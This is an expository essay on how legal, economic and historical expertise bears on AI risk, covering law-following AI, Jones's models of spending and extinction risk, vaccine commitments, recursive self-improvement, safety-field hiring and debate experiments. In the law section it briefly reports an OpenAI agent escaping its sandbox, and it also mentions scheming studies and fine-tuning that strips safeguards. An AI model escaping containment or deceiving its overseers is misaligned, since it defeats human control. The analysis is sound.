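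One experiment suggests that legal methods of interpretation can help AI models apply written principles more consistently. AI companies already give their models such principles, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) observed that different readings of the same principle can lead to inconsistent behaviour. The researchers tried rewriting ambiguous rules, as an agency might amend a regulation, and giving the models instructions on how to interpret rules, much like the canons that guide judges. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, both changes made a panel of AI judges agree more often, though the judges could still agree on a bad reading.

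Critics of law-following AI point out that law is often vague, differs between countries and can be unjust. An agent that obeyed every law of a dictatorship would help persecute people. Partly for this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues focus their proposal on a core of serious laws in countries with reasonably legitimate legal systems. Someone has to choose those laws, and if an AI company does, its lawyers gain considerable influence over what the law means in practice. An agent that declines whenever it is unsure whether a request is legal would also refuse many lawful requests. Human employees handle such doubts by asking a lawyer, and an agent could do the same when the stakes justify the delay.

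Obeying the law is also a low standard. A company can do serious damage legally, especially with a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate. Many crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, and lawyers do not yet agree on what it would mean for software to intend something. Supporters of this standard reply that it is only a minimum, and that legislatures and courts have at least settled the law's content in public, unlike a company's private list of values.

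The technical objection is harder to answer. OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox, and a developer that cannot reliably contain an agent during a test may not be able to make it respect the law of trespass either, whatever its written instructions say. Lawyers can specify the duty and help write test cases, such as a task that an agent can finish only by entering someone else's computer, but getting the agent to stop at that point is a problem for technical AI safety.

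## Economists: pricing risk, growth and preparedness

Gabriel Weil's formula for punitive damages includes the cost of a catastrophe, and a court that used it would need an economist to estimate that cost. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, the amount people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists mostly infer these amounts from surveys and from the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. US agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

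At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American output per head, which is about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people could pay it over a decade or two. The figure may still be too high. Dangerous jobs typically carry yearly risks of around one in 10,000, and 1% is a hundred times larger. Because people have limited money, what they would pay probably rises more slowly than the risk does.

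### How much to spend on AI risk

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, applied this arithmetic to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison is loose, because some businesses would have lost customers whatever anyone decided, as in 1918. Jones also does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

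His model has one average person, who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. In the main case, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing that risk every year for ten years, but the figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption in the main case | Alternative | Best yearly spending under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
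| Money can remove at most half the risk | One fifth | 5.9% |
| One full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk | One fifth | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 10 years | 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count for nothing | One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The figure of 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 a person and, according to Jones's own results, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 a person. The equations in the March 2025 draft seem to mix units, because they measure the benefit in years of income but count ten years of spending as one. If the cost is multiplied by ten to correct this, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. Even the first dollars spent, which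 do the most good, would reduce risk by only about $35,000 worth for every $85,000 spent.

This makes the size of the risk much more important, but it does not ruin the argument. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk of 5% and the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected equation puts the best amount to spend at about 8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was zero in a third of the runs. The simulations use the uncorrected equation, so this average is probably too high as well.

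A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, which is worth paying if it removes at least 0.085 percentage points of risk, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and nobody knows how much risk that much safety work would remove.

Critics object that the probabilities are invented. Jones replied in an article by Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies spending large sums. His reply works if 1% is roughly right or too low. If the true figure is 0.1%, the optimal spending in his own uncorrected model is zero.

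Others object that the same money could do more good elsewhere. By common estimates, some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, far less than $10 million. But when governments spend taxes on safety, they mostly protect their own citizens, and those charities could not save lives for close to that price if they received hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The value of a statistical life also leaves out most of what people would mourn in an extinction, such as the end of every family, language and unfinished project. Jones deliberately excluded future people to show that self-interest alone might justify the spending. Counting a single future generation nearly doubles his figure, and it is hard to justify stopping there. But counting trillions of possible people makes almost any expense look justified, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between expenses.

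### Growth against extinction

Jones had earlier asked, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), whether to use dangerous AI at all. In his model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of δ = 1%. People choose how many years, T, to run it before they switch it off for good.

If consumption starts at 1, it reaches c = e^(gT) after T years, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be utility, a measure of how good life is at consumption c, with death counted as zero. Expected utility is then

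e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

One more year of AI puts δ × u(c) at risk and adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal, which means that

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. AI should therefore run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines, which economists describe with γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and a higher γ means a faster decline.

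| | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, set so that a year of life is worth 6 today | 6 + ln c | 7 − 1/c |
| Value of a year of life | 6 + ln c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption at which that value is 10 | e⁴ ≈ 54.6 | 11/7 ≈ 1.57 |
| Years of AI, T = ln c / 0.10 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total extinction risk, 1 − e^(−0.01T) | 33% | 4.4% |

These results match those Jones published. With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer.

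Both versions use the same growth rate, the same danger and the same value of life today. They differ only in their guess about how much better life would be for people far richer than anyone in the model is now. When γ = 2, utility is already 6 and can never exceed 7, which implies that the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that any amount of money could provide. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, and becoming 55 times richer raises it by two thirds. Wages in dangerous jobs cannot settle which version is right, because they reflect people's choices at today's incomes. Jones prefers γ above 1, partly because logarithmic utility would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing.

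The yearly risk matters just as much, and Jones says his values for it are "completely made up". If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and people should never switch the AI on.

He therefore built a second model that calculates the largest one-time extinction risk people should accept. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the limit with γ = 2 is 4.9%. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. Longer life is worth so much in the model because, unlike extra consumption, it doesn't lose value as people grow richer. The model doesn't need an invented probability of extinction, but someone still has to compare the limit with the actual risk.

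Many philosophers object to discounting, which gives future welfare less weight because it comes later. Discounting makes no difference in Jones's first model, where it scales the gains and losses equally. In the second, its effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. For an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, again with γ = 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The increase comes partly from adding up welfare across a larger population, since people who live longer overlap with more generations.

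Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many would consider extinction worse, and people who do should accept less risk than his limits allow. Both models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which he says could be better than going ahead even when the risk is within the limit.

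### Paying for vaccines that do not exist yet

Economists have had more direct influence on vaccines. A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries has to build its factories before it agrees a price. Once the factories exist, governments can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, and the company cannot recover its investment. Companies that expect this build too little or do not start.

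An advance market commitment is a promise to pay extra for a vaccine that meets a set standard, provided that the company then keeps its price low. Unlike with an ordinary research grant, donors pay only if the vaccine succeeds. Liability creates an incentive through a penalty instead, by making a company expect to pay for harm.

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe the pilot scheme, which they helped to design. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials, so the main aim was to get companies to build enough capacity to make them.

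The designers tied each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised, because with a simple bonus per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund. They expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to 30 million a year would receive 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million, on top of a price of at most $3.50 a dose. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010. By 2016 the scheme was supplying more than 160 million doses a year, and by 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries had received all three doses.

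Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. A later model by researchers in London and Singapore gives almost the same number for the whole period from 2000, when the vaccine was introduced, to 2030 (Medical Xpress, 2024). The two estimates may cover different countries, but the later one suggests that the earlier one was too high.

It is harder to say how many of those children the commitment saved, since donors might have bought the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual". They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries received over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants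 would have been immunised against pneumococcus, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

This is useful evidence, but it comes from one comparison between two vaccines. Gavi, the alliance that ran the scheme, lists other things that helped, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization before the scheme began. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* accepts that nobody can attribute the results to the commitment alone. An open review of the paper, *Unjournal Evals*, called for further checks on its estimates. Kremer and colleagues' best reply is that, at its initial price, the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved. The scheme was therefore worth its cost even if there was only a small chance that it had sped things up.

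Campaigners complained that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that offering too little is worse than offering too much, because children die if the companies refuse. How much worse depends on what else donors could do with the money. They calculate in their appendix that if donors' best alternative costs about $1,600 per year of healthy life, offering $2 a dose would have been a mistake had the chance of refusal been above 1.5%. If the alternative costs $150, that threshold rises to 25%. Both companies later continued supplying the vaccine at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

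### Keeping vaccine factories ready

Vaccine makers have too little reason to build spare capacity for a pandemic. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) estimate that building it beforehand would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic to arrive. Their programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months.

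Glennerster and colleagues expect future pandemics to cost over $700 billion a year in deaths, lost output and lost schooling, a present value of nearly $18 trillion. Those figures imply an effective discount rate of about 4%. At that rate, the $5 billion a year that the preparedness programme needs for ever has a present value of about $125 billion, which brings the programme's total cost to some $185 billion. To leave a net gain of $500 billion, it has to avert about $685 billion of losses, less than 4% of the total. If pandemics were half as frequent as they assume, the programme would still avert more than $340 billion of losses, well above its cost.

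This makes the estimate much sturdier than those for AI. The discount rate also matters less, because it affects both the yearly costs and the losses averted, which both stretch far into the future. The estimated frequency of pandemics is based on real events, though rather old ones. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, slides from November 2022, Glennerster explains that large epidemics are so rare that researchers need a very long record, but that medicine changes over that time. The study she relies on uses data since 1600 and finds a stable relationship between the numbers of smaller and larger epidemics, so researchers can use the more common small ones to help predict large ones.

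No epidemic in that record came from an engineered pathogen. If someone could now make one, the true risk is higher than the record suggests. That strengthens the case for spare factories, provided that a vaccine against the new pathogen can be found quickly, because the factories would be useless until there was a vaccine to make.

The United States acting alone would also have an estimated gain of more than $60 billion. This weakens the excuse that each country should wait for the others. Kremer and colleagues suggest that governments may wait anyway because politicians get little credit for a project whose benefits arrive after they have left office.

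### Will AI research speed itself up?

Jones assumes growth of 10% a year without explaining how AI would produce it. One way it could is by improving the research that produces better AI systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this feedback is strong enough that progress would keep getting faster even if nobody added researchers or computing power.

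In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1.

The paper sets the link from effort to algorithms at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the link from algorithms to capabilities at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The paper has almost no direct evidence on how much more capable models add to research effort, so it calculates how strong that link would have to be for the three values to multiply to 1. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the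 index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

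The conclusion is fairly sensitive to the inputs. In one cited estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would raise the first elasticity to 2.1 and the product from 0.56 to about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The productivity gain may also be uneven. If all of it had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, also above the threshold.

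Other corrections lower the product. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, while research also needs computing power for experiments. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one study they cite found for training models, a fourfold gain in human productivity multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. The product then falls to about 0.2, or 0.4 with the faster estimate for algorithms. "Not yet" therefore looks like the better reading of the average since early 2025, though that average is less informative about the latest models.

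A more direct test also points to "not yet". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people needed about 16 hours, worth some $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on an already fast version. AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

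Even if an acceleration began, it might stop. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, and some ideas may work only with larger training runs. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at most other work. AI research would then speed up, but the wider economy might hardly change, so the feedback would not produce Jones's 10%.

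In a July research note (METR 2026), two members of the team called their figures "very loose". They did not think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks was overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running their own models, which could narrow the range considerably.

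### What past growth suggests

Economic historians can say whether growth has ever sped up in this way. Angus Maddison, who spent decades reconstructing national accounts, estimated that world output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by more than 3% a year after 1950. In 1993 Michael Kremer, who later helped to design the vaccine scheme, suggested that growth sped up because more people have more ideas, which improve technology and so make it possible to feed more people, who have still more ideas.

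A process like this can accelerate without limit. If the first doubling of output takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a curve of this general type to estimates of output over 12,000 years, and its central projection reached infinity in about 2047. He did not take this literally, since some resource would run out first.

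More recent and better data do not show the same pattern. Jones notes that American output per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, computers and the internet. That made Americans about 18 times richer, and at 10% a year the same gain would take around 30 years. Impressive inventions therefore do not necessarily start a loop like Kremer's. The long record shows that such a loop is possible, but it broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if copies of a program can replace researchers, because a company can add copies much faster than parents can raise children who become scientists.

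The oldest figures are also close to guesswork. Estimates of the world's population 2,000 years ago range from about 170 million to 400 million, and researchers estimate the output of most early societies by multiplying such a guess by an income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a single jump at the Industrial Revolution. If there was a single jump, the curve gives no reason to expect another.

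Early industrial Britain also suggests that people may wait a long time to benefit from growth. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Much of the difference went to profits, and wages kept pace with output only after the middle of the 19th century. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

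Historians know far more about British wages than about ancient output, but they still disagree about the size of the pause. To turn a money wage into a real one, they need to know what workers bought and what it cost, including rent, which is poorly recorded. Gregory Clark's 2005 series shows larger gains for workers. Many series also multiply daily wages by an assumed number of working days. In 2019 Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and argued that earlier studies had underestimated how many days people worked in the industrial period. Families may therefore have earned more than Allen's figures suggest, but partly by working more days.

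Jones's models cannot show a pause like this because they contain only one average person. If AI made the average American 57% richer and most of the gain went to the owners of AI companies, most people would bear the same risk of extinction for a gain of much less than 57%. But poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so dividing the gains fairly could justify more risk than his average suggests. British wages eventually caught up, but employers still needed workers to run the machines. If AI can do nearly all work, there is less reason to expect wages to recover.

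Growth records contain almost no information about δ, the extinction risk in Jones's ratio, because they all come from a species that has survived. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. That limit does not apply to AI, which has existed in powerful forms for only a few years. Even if AI carried a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the first ten years.

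## Jobs, technical training and automation

Charles Jones studies AI risk at a business school and Gabriel Weil studies it at a law school. A university post lets a specialist take up a new subject without changing employers. But such posts are hard to get, and many people who want to work on these risks have to look for jobs elsewhere.

### Employers and ways in

In biosecurity, national governments matter most because they control nearly all the intelligence work, diplomacy and regulation. *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on socially beneficial careers, lists political science, security studies and international relations as relevant subjects, alongside epidemiology and synthetic biology. People often enter the field through fellowships, which are temporary paid posts that also serve as training. The guide suggests several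 American ones, but President Trump ended one of them, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, in February 2025. Governments tend to reserve sensitive security work for their own citizens, so a foreign specialist may find it easier to get a job at a university or think tank.

Jonathan Coopersmith and Arthur Daemmrich, writing for the American Historical Association (2025), report that US federal agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office had been hiring more people with skills that history programmes teach. The second Trump administration then made large cuts. Coopersmith and Daemmrich expect federal hiring to recover eventually and suggest state governments in the meantime, but they don't say how many historians were hired before or after the cuts.

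Think tanks such as RAND employ social scientists to write for officials, and the Centre for the Governance of AI runs summer and winter fellowships for researchers. Foundations commission studies and decide whose work to fund. AI companies hire lawyers and economists, and Anthropic employs a philosopher, Amanda Askell, to work on the character of its Claude models.

### The scarce generalists

In April 2026 three people who work on training programmes for AI safety claimed that researchers are no longer the hardest people to find. Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026), in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, argue that the field is much shorter of generalists, by which they mean programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and others who get projects done. They give these estimates:

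| | Research | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship programmes | About 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | About 300 |
| People already working in the field | A few thousand | A few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical vacancy | Dozens | Often 0 to 5 |

The first three rows are weak evidence of a shortage. Research fellows outnumber other fellows by roughly eight to one, but researchers also outnumber non-researchers in the field by about ten to one, so the programmes are broadly in proportion to the field. The claim of a shortage therefore rests mainly on the last row, which is based on the experience of Topaz and colleagues and anecdotes from organisations they know. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders in the field. They do not name the organisations because they had not asked permission, so nobody else can check the figures.

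A vacancy may draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only five are qualified. Qualified applicants need general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides. Experienced managers from other fields usually lack that knowledge. One reader with more than 12 years of experience building organisations replied that employers kept rejecting applications on paper for lack of a background in AI safety. Another doubted that demand for staff could be so great if people had to do months of unpaid work to get a job.

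Employers respond that a manager in a small organisation has to decide which projects matter, and someone with a poor grasp of the risks may choose badly. An organiser of educational programmes who replied to the post had also struggled with outside hires, and found good staff by watching which volunteers got things done. People still disagree about how long an outsider needs to learn the subject. An operations manager at a think tank thought two or three weeks would be enough, while one of the post's defenders said it could take months and that outsiders often failed.

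A second study, published soon afterwards, found a less uniform shortage. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Personal connections were the most common way into these jobs. One small research organisation said it had no shortage because it had recently filled its gap through a referral, while others lacked senior people who knew how businesses and governments work. The interviewers were trying to move into such jobs and acknowledge that this made them more likely to see a shortage.

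BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement of an online panel, says that two recent analyses "converge on the same diagnosis" and repeats the figures on applicants. But those figures come from only one of the two analyses, and, as with New York's quarantine in 1918, several reports can share a single source. BlueDot is also not neutral, since it trains people to enter the field.

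Kairos and Constellation, the organisations behind the original post, also had a programme to advertise. They were launching the Generator Residency, a three-month course in Berkeley for generalists. About 1,500 people applied, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the 27 who got in, fewer than one applicant in fifty. The low acceptance rate could reflect a shortage of suitable people, but a shortage of openings would explain it equally well.

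The claim is hardly about historians, lawyers and economists. A lawyer who studies liability at a think tank counts as a researcher in the table, and Topaz and colleagues say that organisations can usually hire experienced people for legal, financial and personnel work without any background in AI safety. They consider it harder to find people who can run things and also have an insider's knowledge of the field. A history degree doesn't provide that combination, but it doesn't rule it out. Yordanos Asmare, who spoke on BlueDot's panel, has a degree in English literature and leads personnel work at FAR.AI, a research laboratory, after more than ten years of similar work elsewhere.

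### Historians who apply, and historians as historians

80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* is by a writer who assumed the field had no use for her and went to graduate school in medieval history. She now tells people like herself that technical organisations also need to hire staff, run events, raise money and explain their work. She recommends learning about AI and its risks, publishing a few pieces and making past achievements easy for an employer to see.

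80,000 Hours' *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse* is much less encouraging. It calls this career "exceptionally competitive" because universities have too few posts for people with doctorates, and it describes a humanities doctorate as a poor fallback. Someone who is good with numbers may be safer studying economic history in an economics department. The guide describes its research as a shallow investigation and gives no figures specifically for history posts. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, one of the few employers it names outside ordinary departments, closed in 2025.

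The two guides are compatible because they cover different jobs. The first recommends work in communications, operations and government, where its author's training might help her write and judge evidence but where she would compete with graduates in any subject. It does not suggest that anyone will pay her to study the Middle Ages. The second is about people who want to do historical research for a living.

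There seems to be some unmet demand for that research. Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it could find little that met its needs. According to the guide, most existing work does not try to draw lessons that somebody could act on. But this is only one funder paying for some research on a subject of special interest to funders, so it doesn't show that funders would support many historians for a whole career.

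Coopersmith and Daemmrich think history departments could close part of this gap by having graduate students write short policy briefs that begin with the conclusion, and by giving academics credit towards promotion for work that officials use. They point out that "It's complicated" is an accurate answer to most historical questions but not much use to officials, who already know that when they ask.

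### How much technical training?

Many AI policy proposals leave difficult technical details for others to work out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, told agencies to create guidance and benchmarks for testing AI systems, especially for their use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. It did not say what the tests should contain or what result would be acceptable. People who understand the systems have to supply these details, and they can also spot errors that a lawyer would miss. According to one second-hand account, an influential American policymaker learned only recently that fine-tuning a model, which can remove its safeguards, takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. The policymaker then came to favour restricting the open release of some models.

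This is a good argument for including technical people in policy work, but it doesn't settle whether a historian should become one. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* reports that policy employers in Washington can be keen to hire people with fairly modest technical credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science. The article predates the EU's adoption of its AI Act in 2024, and many more people have entered AI policy since, so the advantage may have shrunk. A degree may also help mainly because it persuades employers.

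Tasks vary a lot in how much technical knowledge they require. Whoever drafted the clause in the New York and Illinois laws that counts later training towards the threshold had to know that developers keep training a model after its first run. A lawyer can learn that from an engineer in an afternoon. Learning to judge whether a developer's test would reveal a dangerous ability takes far longer, and a lawyer would do better to find a colleague who already knows how. For most specialists, a few months of study seems well worth the time. A two-year degree is harder to justify unless they want to change professions, since they would start well behind the engineers and might neglect the skill that made them useful.

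### The experimenters that AI safety asked for

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted people who could design careful experiments on human judgement and work with machine learning researchers. The title, which is much broader, has encouraged many people with degrees in sociology or politics.

Irving and Askell had in mind a method called debate, which might allow people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which to believe. The method is useful only if judges tend to pick the true answer, which depends on how people reason and what misleads them. AI systems could not yet argue well enough to test this directly, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead. Two people who know a subject debate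 a question whose answer the experimenters know, with one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of a judge who knows much less. The experimenters can then change the rules or the judge's training and see whether judges do better.

Researchers ran such experiments, with mixed results. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano studied debates about physics problems, and in 2020 they described a serious weakness. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater might know the conclusion was false but be unable to find the mistake. In 2022 a team led from New York University found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had no time to read properly.

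Longer debates worked better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read, except for quotations the debaters showed them. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might have been told to defend a wrong answer. The next year Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% when they had no help. These results are encouraging, but a quotation from a story is easy to verify. Debate may not work as well for questions where the judge has nothing solid to check, such as whether a complicated safety plan is sound.

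The research created few jobs for social scientists. By one estimate from about 2022, there were at most two openings a year of the kind Irving and Askell described, for people who could program and had roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind said the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not experiments on people. Language models have since replaced people as debaters, but researchers still need human judges and someone who knows how to test them.

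### Too few outsiders

Critics of the field's culture would reply that the field already has plenty of technical people and listens too little to anyone else. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, many of whom live and socialise together in London and the San Francisco area. Much of its money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Coefficient Giving alone has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain from annoying it, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

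The article's best example of repeated work concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model. Language technology researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety tend to rediscover methods that academics already had. This duplication comes from ignoring other researchers' journals, but both groups are technical, so employing a historian would not necessarily have prevented it.

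Psychology provides a better example. In the 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. Critics later argued that the researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into the animals' signs. In a 2025 paper, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system appears to deceive people in pursuit of its own aims, could repeat those mistakes. Claims of scheming come mostly from a small group of people who already expected AI to be dangerous. The paper calls for more rigour without dismissing the danger. An engineer who did not know about the ape studies could also have asked for control conditions, but might not have noticed how closely the problem resembled one that psychology had already faced.

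Insiders have practical reasons for working this way. Conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI research, and hiring someone a colleague can vouch for is quicker than assessing a stranger. But hiring managers find it hardest to assess specialists whose knowledge is least familiar to them. To help fix this, two of the Generator residents organised a free three-day workshop in September 2026 to introduce experienced professionals from law, government and other fields to organisations that might need them.

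### What the Microsoft score measures

In July 2025 researchers at Microsoft published a ranking of occupations by how applicable AI is to their work, and historians came second, behind interpreters and translators. News outlets presented it as a list of endangered jobs, though Fortune reported Microsoft's caveat that a high score does not mean AI will eliminate a job.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to any of 332 general work activities in O\*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. An activity counted as "covered" if it made up at least 0.05% of use, which in their main sample of 100,000 conversations is equivalent to about 50 conversations. Each covered activity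 then got two further values. Completion, c, is the share of its conversations in which the chatbot finished the task, as judged by a language model. Scope, s, is the share in which the chatbot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The score for an occupation is

score = sum of (c × s × w) over all covered activities,

where w is the importance of the activity to the occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this once for what users were trying to do and once for what the chatbot did, and take the average.

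An invented occupation with three equally important activities shows how one of these calculations works.

| Activity | Share of chatbot use | c | s | w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.18 |
| Presenting research | 0.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.13 |
| Inspecting old buildings | 0.01% | – | – | 1/3 | 0 |

The score for historians is 0.31. It would be the same if no historian had ever used the chatbot, because the study has no data on who its users were. For example, a schoolchild's question about the French Revolution counts as data on what AI can do for historians.

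Historians scored 0.48, with 0.91 for coverage, 0.85 for completion and 0.56 for scope. Campbell (2025), in *The Historian in the Age of AI*, objects that the study replaced historians' real tasks with vague ones. According to O\*NET, historians gather data from archives, court records, diaries and photographs. The study uses the broader category of gathering information from various sources, which a chatbot can certainly do when the sources are online. If everyone in the invented occupation gathered information from undigitized paper files, the first row should contribute nothing, and the score would fall from 0.31 to 0.13.

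Campbell, a historian at Cambridge, also points out that the study never checked whether the answers were true. Users could give a thumbs up or down, and a language model judged whether each task was complete, but users may be pleased with a wrong answer. The judging was also fairly unreliable. People who checked a sample of another chatbot's conversations agreed with one another only slightly more than chance about whether it had completed the task, and the language model did no better.

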